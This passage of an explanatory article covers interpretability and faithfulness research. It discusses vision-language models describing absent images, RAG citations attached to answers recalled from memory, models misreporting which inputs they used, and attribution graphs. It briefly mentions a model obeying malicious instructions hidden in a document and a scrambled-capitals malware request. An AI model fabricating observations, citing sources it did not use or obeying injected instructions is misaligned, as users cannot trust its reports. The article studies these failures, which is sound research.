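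The prompt probably contributed to this, because it stated that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which suggests there is something to diagnose. Other prompts can produce the opposite result. When GPT-5 was asked whether a missing chest X-ray had any abnormal findings, it wrote a full report and concluded there was no acute abnormality.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that these descriptions lean towards disease because of how training images are selected. Images tend to enter training collections because they show something noteworthy, so the most likely image for a medical question is one that shows disease. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

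### Good scores without any images

The researchers then removed the images from six standard benchmarks. Four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. These are the results for two of the models on three of the benchmarks, calculated from the paper's counts of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 62% | 44% | 71% |
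| | Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 32% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 66% | 44% | 67% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 38% | 49% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76% | 48% | 63% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 45% | 55% |

The paper reports that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. By its own figures, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 32% on MicroVQA without images and gained 37 points with them.

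The share of its score that a model keeps without images also includes lucky guesses. On a yes/no benchmark, a model that scores 75% with images would keep two thirds of that score by guessing at random. MicroVQA has five options per question, so guessing gives about 20%. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's scores leaves 24 without images and 42 with them, so it kept 57% of what it scored above chance. That is lower than the unadjusted 71%, but still a lot for questions about microscope images.

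The researchers trained a small text-only version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not encountered, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Without images, it must have learned patterns in how the questions were written. The radiologists hadn't practised on 100,000 similar questions, so this was not a fair comparison of skill in radiology. The result proves that a model can score highly on ReXVQA without an X-ray, but not that the multimodal models got their scores that way.

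GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of 30 subjects and rose in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes, reasoning cautiously from the question when told to guess and also exploiting hidden patterns in the benchmark when it proceeds as if there were an image. Results from one model and one wording are weak evidence for this, especially as the new instruction also required a written reason. But benchmark developers often ask models to guess in order to find questions that don't need the image, and this method evidently misses some.

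### Have newer models improved?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the models in the Stanford study, and nobody seems to have published Phantom-0 results for the current ones. Other tests give little reason to assume the problem went away by itself. In June 2026, Miah and colleagues reported rates between 57.3% and 75.0% for 14 models on 19,004 samples.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a test that removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. GPT-5.1 Thinking attempted an answer 34% of the time, and its successor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, 89%. OpenAI found that strict formatting rules were partly responsible. A prompt that allows only an integer as the answer leaves no room to report a missing chart. With more lenient rules, GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 54% of the time, still worse than GPT-5.1's 34%.

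Larger models may do better. On a test with blank and mismatched images, Ahmed and colleagues measured rates of 45% for the Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters, 39% for the one with 32 billion and 28% for the one with 72 billion.

### Why the written reasoning is not evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user might take a sentence such as "there is a bright area in the left hemisphere" as proof that the model examined the scan. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with an image and those they wrote without one. How strongly a piece of text supports the view that the model used an image depends on the ratio

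p(text | the model used the image) / p(text | the model had no image).

If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the text is no evidence either way, however detailed it is. The paper doesn't report a blind test of whether people can tell the two kinds of description apart, so the ratio may not be exactly 1, but a reader who has only the text still can't rely on it.

A reader who also has the image can better judge whether the model saw it. A correct detail is stronger evidence if it would have been hard to guess. If the description gives a Texas plate number, BYR 3342, and the photograph shows that plate, the model almost certainly read it, because it would be very unlikely to guess the number. "The lungs are clear" is weak evidence even when it is true, because it matches most chest X-rays.

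An attribution map is not much help here because there are no image patches to score. If a program substitutes a black placeholder, the software can draw a map, but the scores from a complete method with a black baseline would sum to exactly 0.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model might also answer as if it had no image when it has one. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this from the model's internal activity. They ran each question with and without its image and compared the two responses. If the answers were the same and the wording was similar, they labelled the with-image response "mirage-like". If the model had declined or expressed uncertainty without the image, they labelled it "non-mirage-like". They left out most other cases as ambiguous.

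They also had a language model paraphrase each question four times. When one version led to a mirage-like response and another did not, they had a pair with the same image and nearly the same question. They trained linear probes on these pairs and tested the probes on balanced sets, where chance is 50%. As a control, they trained a simple text classifier (Naive Bayes) to predict the label from the words of the response.

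| Model | Benchmark | Text classifier | Probe | Probe on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 62% | 75% | 97% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 58% | 65% | 91% |
| | MedXpertQA | 67% | 68% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 59% | 72% | 96% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 55% | 58% | 79% |
| | MedXpertQA | 45% | 57% | 76% |

The ordinary probe beats the text classifier in all six rows, but by three points or less in two of them. The margin is convincing only on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions.

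The results in the last column look much better, but that probe has access to half of what defines the right answer. It uses the difference between the model's activations with and without the image, and the labels come from comparing the same two runs. If the activations without the image include a response such as "I cannot see an image", almost any classifier could recover the label. A fair control would give the text classifier both responses too.

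A deeper problem is that the labels describe what a model does when the image is missing. As with the blank-image test, a model that gives the same answer without the image may still have used the image when it had one. At best, the probes detect whether a model would make up an answer without the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also propose two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text alone and one in which it answers from an internal representation it has formed of the absent image. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the question text reveals little about the answer. To measure how much the text reveals, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer after the real question with its log-probability after the bare prompt "What is the answer?" On MMMU-Pro, the real question raised the log-probability by 1.20 on average, which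 multiplies the probability by about 3.3, while on VQA-RAD it lowered the log-probability by 0.41. This fits their proposal but doesn't show that an internal image exists, and they present the distinction as a hypothesis.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues argue that mirages follow from how developers train multimodal models. Training rewards a model for predicting the answer A from the question Q and the image V. The most that a model can lose by ignoring the image is

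H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about the answer. If the answer to a certain kind of question is "no" 95% of the time, this loss is at most 0.29 bits per question, compared with up to 1 bit if "yes" and "no" are equally common. Training data also rarely contain missing or mismatched images, so nothing teaches the model to decline.

Their method, TIDE, adds such cases. The first stage trains the connector between the vision encoder and the language model to match each question with its own image. In the second stage, every training question appears four times: with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's chest X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. The model learns to answer when the image is right and decline in the other three cases.

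The researchers trained ten models, some of them several times from different random starts, for a total of 15 runs. They counted a response to a blank or wrong image as a mirage unless it pointed out the problem or described what the image really showed. The rate fell in every run, from between 45.0% and 88.2% before training to between 2.9% and 18.1% afterwards. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, the results by type of image were:

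| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages on blank images | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages on wrong images of a different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages on wrong images of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Refusals on the right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row shows the drawback, which is that the model refused between 3.5% and 25% of valid images across the four runs. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, had the lowest mirage rate of all but refused 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

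The training examples seem to matter more than the theory behind the first stage. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the right image, its mirage rate rose from 45% to 96%. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable text questions left the rate at 77%, while training on all four image types lowered it to 6%. The first stage alone made mirages more common. The paper's main theorem also covers a different version of that stage, but this version, which the researchers trained only as a check, barely reduced mirages.

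A separate check on the image can do nearly as well. Miah and colleagues used a frozen copy of CLIP to compare the question with the image and withheld answers when the two didn't match, which lowered the mirage rate to 7.5%. In Ahmed and colleagues' own comparison, a similar filter matched TIDE's mirage rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with slightly fewer refusals, but TIDE kept more correct answers because a filter can only discard answers, not improve them. Ben-Levi and colleagues' probes did less well as a filter, leaving a mirage rate of 13%, compared with 6% for a model trained with the second stage alone.

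After such training, an answer is good evidence that the image wasn't blank, but weaker evidence that the answer came from the image. A model could check that it has received a chest X-ray and then answer from the language prior. The table suggests that something like this still happens. When the image was of the right kind but belonged to another question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered as if it were the right one about a quarter of the time.

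### Asking the model which input it used

Researchers can ask a model what its answer depended on, but they need a way to check the reply. In one task in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) give a model a film's plot summary and poster and ask it to list the film's genres. The model also states which genres it would have listed from the summary alone and from the poster alone. The researchers then test these statements by running the model on each input separately.

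The researchers' rule counts an input as sufficient if it reproduces the joint answer by itself. Suppose the model answers "comedy, romance" when given both the summary and the poster. It reports that the summary alone would have given "comedy, romance" and the poster alone "comedy", which implies that it needed only the summary. When the researchers test each input separately, the summary gives "drama, romance" and the poster gives "comedy". Neither matches the joint answer, so under the rule the model needed both inputs and its explanation was wrong. If each input alone had given "comedy, romance", the rule would have returned "either".

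Javadov and colleagues tested eight open models and two proprietary ones, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. These are the pooled results for films:

| What the answer needed | By the model's account | By the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only the summary | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Only the poster | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Both | 14.3% | 38.0% |

Models therefore overstate how often one input is enough. (These are totals, so they don't show how often a model was right about a particular film.)

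The models were worse at predicting the effect of an input they had not yet received. Given only the summary or only the poster, the median model predicted that the missing input would change its answer for 9.6% of films, but its answer changed for 70.1%. Across ten models, four tasks and two missing inputs, answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 cases, and in the other two no answers changed. Warnings that the input was insufficient were usually justified, but on the film task the median model gave one for only 13.9% of the answers that later changed.

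Some of this gap comes from a sentence in the prompt telling models that repeating the same genres was the expected reply if the missing input would add nothing. Without that sentence, the median prediction for two of the models rose from 10% to 32%, still far below the 69% of answers that changed.

It is less clear that the missing input caused the changes. Genre lists are very unstable, and a single added genre counts as a new answer. Adding the request for a self-report, with the inputs held fixed, changed the open models' lists for about 60% of films. Supplying the missing summary or poster, with the wording held fixed, changed them for about 61%. The models did fail to predict how often their answers would change, but many of the changes may have had little to do with the content of the new input. Supplying a poster from a different film would show how much of the effect depends on having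 the right poster.

When a model's account agrees with the rule, the model has correctly predicted its own answers on reduced inputs. A fluent description of an image cannot establish that. But this agreement doesn't show which input the model used when it had both. If the summary alone and the poster alone each lead to "comedy", the rule returns "either", even if the model ignored the poster. Javadov and colleagues make the same reservation when they describe their standard as behavioural and make no claim about internal computation.

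Disagreement isn't conclusive either, because the rule can be wrong. An input without the evidence can still reproduce an answer by luck or from a language prior. In a small test with 55 driving questions, annotators had marked which camera view contained the answer, and the researchers split the views into two sets. When a model's account named a single set, it was right 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the rule when it named a single set.

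The rule also lacks a run with neither the summary nor the poster, which is the condition that exposes mirages. Given only a film's title, one of the Qwen models reached 93% of the genre score it achieved with both. If the model answers "comedy, romance" from the title alone, it will probably give the same answer when it also has either the summary or the poster, and the rule will attribute the answer to both inputs even though the model needed neither.

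## An answer from memory with a citation attached

A language model can ignore the documents it is given, just as a multimodal model can ignore an image. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer with numbered citations. The citation [1] suggests that the answer came from passage 1, but the model may have learned the answer in training and then cited a passage that happens to agree.

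### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and as faithful if the passage also helped to cause the statement. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and passage 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". If a model takes the answer from the passage and writes "Berlin [1]", the citation is both correct and faithful. A model that already knows the answer and then looks for a matching passage will also write "Berlin [1]", but its citation is correct without being faithful.

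Answering from memory and attaching a citation hardly matters when the question is what the capital of Germany is. It matters more when a fact has changed since the model's training, because the model may give the old figure and cite a document containing the new one.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether citations simply follow matching words. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. The model answered a question from five Wikipedia passages, then the researchers copied a short phrase from its answer into a different passage and asked again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if they had picked it at random, 57% if it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

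Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the copied phrase. When they altered passages that the model had already cited for something else, the model cited them somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the phrase, it cited them 100% of the time, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages that it cited. The earlier study had no such control, so its 55% is hard to interpret.

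The control rate for relevant but uncited passages was zero. Adding four copied words moved the citation to such a passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers had broadly similar rates, though the study could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points.

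These experiments show how easily matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but they don't show that the answer came from memory. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, and the model cited the summary instead. The model could still have taken the answer from the article and attached the wrong citation number. The altered summary also mentioned the Joker just before the added words, so it had become weak evidence for the answer.

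van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the same question with a relevant document and with an unrelated one, and copied activations between the runs. When the document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the decision to cite depended heavily on activations at the word "Uganda" in the question, and less on those at the answer. They conclude that the model relies on shallow matching of names and may choose a citation separately from the answer. But the unrelated documents lacked both the name and the answer. A document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital would be a better test of whether a matching name is enough.

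### Changing the fact in the passages

A more direct test is to change the fact and see whether the answer changes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

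For example, researchers changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in the source passages. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote that the empire began in 1037, and it cited two passages that no longer contained that date. In another case, the same model repeated an altered date, writing that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967.

| Model | Answers from memory | Share of these with a citation | Share of answers from the passages with a citation |
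|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

A citation therefore barely helps a reader tell whether an answer came from memory or from the cited source. Larger Qwen models tended to answer from memory more often, but none of the models in the study is large by current standards.

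The rates depend on details of the method. In their first version, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage could still have the title "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off.

That pattern suggests that some models read the altered passage and rejected it. A model is right to doubt that a medieval empire began in 1866, and it may still have relied on the original passage. Qwen2.5-14B openly questioned the altered value in about a quarter of all cases. Abbas and colleagues accept that the test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence, so the figures for small changes are the most informative.

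The test can also err in the other direction. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the answers, but it adopted the false number from the passages in 191 of them. The model therefore tends to follow the passages when they contradict its memory. When the two agree, as they usually do, the answer could have come from either.

Automatic citation checkers, which are models that estimate whether a passage supports a statement, did no better than chance at separating the two kinds of answer. Abbas and colleagues argue that they failed because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect failure with unaltered passages, but it doesn't explain this result, because none of the altered passages contained the number that the model gave from memory. A good checker should have noticed the mismatch.

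### Removing passages

*ContextCite* tries to measure directly which parts of the documents an answer depends on. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove a random selection of sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half, and record the probability p of the original answer. They repeat this, typically 32 times, and fit the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

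Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and wᵢ is its attribution score. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the answer. The fitting method favours formulas in which most scores are zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. That is why 32 runs can be enough for a document with 98 sentences.

This works well when the output could only have come from the documents, not from the model's memory. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a document and the model obeyed them, *ContextCite* ranked the instructions as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

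Facts are harder to trace to a source. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.92 with the cited passage and 0.90 without it. The log-odds are ln(0.92 / 0.08) = 2.442 and ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.197, so the passage adds only 0.245, which multiplies the odds by about 1.28. The answer therefore hardly depends on the passage, even if the passage fully supports it.

One explanation is that the model already knows the answer. Another is that a second passage contains the same fact and either one is enough. Removing both passages distinguishes these explanations:

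| Passages in the prompt | The model knows the answer | The model needs one of the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Only one | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.88 | 0.05 |

Removing one passage at a time gives each passage a score of 0.245 in both columns. *ContextCite* does better because its random selections sometimes leave out both passages. If we ignore its preference for zeros, its score for a passage is the average of what the passage adds when the other is present and when the other is missing. This average is about 0.22 if the model can answer without the passages and 2.69 if it needs one of them.

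More copies weaken this advantage. If five passages contain the fact and any one is enough, a passage makes a large difference only when the other four are missing, which happens in one of 16 random selections. Its score falls to about 0.3, close to the score when the model answers from memory. In 32 runs, only one prompt would be expected to lack all five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may fail when many sources contain the same information.

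Faster methods can make this worse. *AttriBoT* (2024) saves time by removing whole paragraphs first and then testing individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. If two paragraphs contain the same fact, removing either may change little, and the method could discard both. The method in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) is designed to credit a source only for what the rest of the context cannot supply. That avoids splitting credit between copies, but it also gives little credit to an otherwise useful passage if another one repeats it.

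Tests of these methods can hide the problem by leaving out repeated facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a procedure that masks each part of a page to find the evidence for an answer and then discards ambiguous cases. The procedure kept 68% of questions whose evidence appeared once on the page, but only 37% of those whose evidence was repeated.

Removing a passage can also fail to reveal its indirect influence on an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the birth year already in the answer, so removing the passage with the birth year may not change the stated age.

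As with the blank-image test, a model that gives the same answer with every passage removed may still have taken that answer from a passage when it had them. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), which trains models to report which information they relied on, likewise counts a source as having no influence if it only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway.

Two recent studies tested whether removal scores can separate memory from context. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) trained three open models on cybersecurity texts, then gave them a mixture of passages from those texts and passages they had not encountered. Scores from four attribution methods correctly identified which kind a passage was at most 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it looks, because a model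 can use a passage from the prompt even if it has trained on it.

Abbas and colleagues used the altered numbers to label each answer, which comes closer to testing where the answer came from. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, and *ContextCite* scored 0.51 on the one model they tried. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without all the passages did best, averaging 0.79. But this comparison mostly detects whether the model could give the number without any passages. Among answers that Qwen2.5-7B could give that way, the score dropped from 0.78 to 0.65.

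### Tracing a recalled fact to the training data

If an answer came from memory, an explanation could point to the training data instead of the prompt. *OLMoTrace* (2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose developers have access to the full training data. It searches trillions of tokens in real time and displays documents that contain the same wording as parts of the answer. The paper describes these as places where the model "may have learned" the wording. That caution is appropriate because a common fact may appear in thousands of documents, and the model may have learned it from a paraphrase that the search cannot find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a longer piece of code stopped *OLMoTrace* from ranking the true source first.

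Influence functions aim to find causes instead of matching words. They estimate how a prediction would change if developers removed one training text and trained the model again. The basic formula is

influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(text),

where g is the gradient of the model's prediction error with respect to its weights, and H describes how the training error curves around the final weights. Roughly, a text scores highly if training on it pushes the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely. Calculating H exactly is impossible for a large model, so researchers use approximations.

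Texts that strongly influence a model's answer often don't contain the fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) developed TrackStar, a method for finding influential texts, and applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters. In a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the top ten results from BM25, a standard keyword search, included a sentence that supported the fact for 77% of facts, compared with 50% for TrackStar. But when the researchers gave the model one more training step on a retrieved sentence, TrackStar's sentences raised the probability of the answer by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.41% for BM25's sentences and 0.52% for sentences known to contain the fact.

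Some influential texts seem to support a guess. In a larger collection, the top result for the claim that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The top result for a question about a Dutch writer's native language was a text that gave Amsterdam as the writer's birthplace.

The extra training step is weak evidence about how the model originally learned a fact. If the model learned the fact early and well, training on another sentence containing it will change little. The test also favours TrackStar, which selects texts by their gradients, because a training step uses those same gradients to change the model.

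Removing or replacing training texts gives better evidence, but the results differ. *TRAK* (2023) reported that removing the texts its influence method ranked highest before training caused a large drop in a small model's recall, while removing the texts that expressed the facts did not. In *Rewriting History* (2025), replacing relevant documents during training lowered accuracy in every experiment, and documents chosen by BM25, which matches words, had a larger effect than those chosen by a neural search method. Word matching can therefore find documents that contributed to an answer, at least as a group.

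The most careful recent test is *Under the Influence* by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026). They trained small models on Wikipedia and on a collection of openly licensed texts, then trained them again without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one part, if that part was not too common. The first Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data covered well right, and the retrained model got 261 of these wrong. It still got the others right, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences or because the model could guess the facts from related ones.

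For the lost facts, the removed sentences as a group were evidently a cause. Influence functions recovered only some of those sentences. For the Wikipedia model, at most 26% of the ten highest-scoring sentences, on average, mentioned both parts of the fact, and for the other model at most 35% did. In a breakdown for one method on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one part.

These figures may understate how well the methods find causes. Sindlinger and colleagues counted a sentence as a success only if it mentioned both parts of the fact, although they had also removed many sentences that mentioned only one. Some of the apparent failures could therefore have helped the model learn the fact. Testing a single sentence would require retraining the model with only that sentence removed, and the result might depend on random variation between training runs.

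For a recalled fact, a system could report that the answer stayed the same without the passages and list training documents that contain the fact. It should label those documents as places where the fact appears, since neither matching words nor a high influence score establishes that the model learned the fact there.

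## An answer reached through unseen intermediate steps

A recalled fact can also be a step towards another answer. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". A good attribution map for "Austin" highlights "Dallas" and "capital". It can't highlight "Texas", because that word isn't in the prompt. The map would look the same whether the model identified the state first and then its capital, or had memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

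Editing the prompt doesn't reveal the intermediate step either. If "Oakland" replaces "Dallas", the answer should change to "Sacramento" whether or not the model identifies California along the way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for this step inside the model using attribution graphs, which trace influence from the prompt, through concepts represented inside the model, to the next word.

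### A substitute with readable parts

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore built a substitute for a model's feed-forward layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its artificial neurons, called features, each read the model's internal state at one layer and contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The researchers trained the transcoder to reproduce the original layers' outputs while keeping few features active at a time. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. To label a feature, researchers read texts that activate it, and if the texts are about Texas, they call it a "Texas" feature.

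On an 18-layer test model, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases, although the test left out the easiest tokens. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the substitute's output match the original's exactly by adding error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and by copying the original model's attention patterns. They point out that the substitute may still reach that output by a different mechanism.

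### Drawing and pruning the graph

With the attention patterns fixed, the influence of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

The influences on a feature add up to its total input. This resembles the completeness rule, but it applies at every step inside the model instead of once between input and output.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the software has to remove most of them. It ignores the signs of the influences arriving at each node, turns them into shares that add up to 1, and multiplies the shares along each path. If "Austin" gets 60% of its input from "Texas", and "Texas" gets 90% of its input from "Dallas", this path gives "Dallas" 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the influence on "Austin". The software adds up all the paths from a node to get its total influence, then drops the nodes with the least.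 This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

In the finished graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group that promotes naming a capital. Both routes lead to "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

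This account describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the original model by changing the activity of these features while it ran. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes naming a capital, it gave words that weren't capitals.

They then ran the Oakland prompt to find the features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the unseen step, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced "Sacramento".

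The swap doesn't show how much the original answer depended on "Texas", because the shortcut might have been enough to produce "Austin". Some swaps also needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the new features represented a place that wasn't a US state.

### Known and unknown names

The same method can help explain why a model declines to answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him. It completed a sentence about him with "Pickleball" when the prompt lacked the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant.

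The graph for the apology contains a group of "can't answer" features, which get their input from features that are active in any conversation with the assistant, so declining seems to be the default. A second group, for unfamiliar names, adds to the effect and also seems to be active by default whenever a name appears.

A question about Michael Jordan activates features for him, which activate "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, which fit the definition of an encoded absence because adding a familiar name makes them less active. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

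The model can invent an answer when it recognises a name but lacks the relevant fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and substantially suppressing them made the model decline to answer, as it already did for a less well-known researcher. An input map could correctly highlight Karpathy's name without showing that the name's familiarity had helped to switch off the model's default of declining.

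Standard attribution graphs can miss this mechanism too, because they include only active features. A successful answer about Jordan depends on the "can't answer" features being inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing the prompts about Jordan and Batkin.

### Does the model normally use these features?

Lindsey and colleagues had to push the features well beyond their usual activity to get interesting effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

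Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined this problem in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model in which earlier researchers had found similar features. Pushing the unknown-name feature far beyond its natural range made the model decline much more often, but setting it to a value within that range barely changed anything. They also copied the feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one, and calculated

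(rate of declining after copying − rate before) / (natural difference in rates).

Suppose a model declines 10% of questions about known names and 60% of those about unknown ones. If copying the feature's value raises the first rate to 15%, the feature reproduces 5 points of the 50-point gap, or 10%. Che and Li found that this share was small for the published features. The method detected a strong effect for a different feature set, which handles subject-verb agreement, so the test isn't simply too strict. The result shows that successful steering is weak evidence that a model normally relies on what was steered, even when the feature's label fits the behaviour perfectly. It doesn't refute the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which concerns a different model and involves groups of features.

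Other models may not decline by default. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models and compared the highest logit for a token that begins an answer with the highest logit for one that begins a refusal such as "I don't know". The push towards answering built up in earlier layers, and the push towards declining came later and was often too weak to overcome it. The models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

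The difference from Claude may come from the models' training or from the questions. Many of the unanswerable questions lacked a necessary document or had no definite answer, so the models could still have been familiar with their subjects, as in the Karpathy case. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests that such cases are hard to correct. Researchers trained a model to decline questions for which it had invented answers based on things it associated with the subject, but it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

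### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even in those cases the graphs cover a small part of what the model computes.

Error nodes are one reason tracing fails. They influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show where their values came from. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, almost every node on the request was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal.

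Attention causes a different problem. Asked when World War II ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the list of options, which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The model had used attention to select the correct option, and the method copies attention patterns without explaining them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

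The transcoder can also hide real steps because its features can write directly to much later layers, which shortens the paths in the graph. For one prompt about capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had a separate transcoder. Much of the difference is repetition, such as one "Copenhagen" feature activating another, and removing it makes the graph easier to read. But in the longer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforced each other, which the shorter graph doesn't show. A direct connection in a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model took no step in between.

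Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the features inside models. Anthropic has also released open-source tools for drawing the graphs.

### Graphs for models that take images

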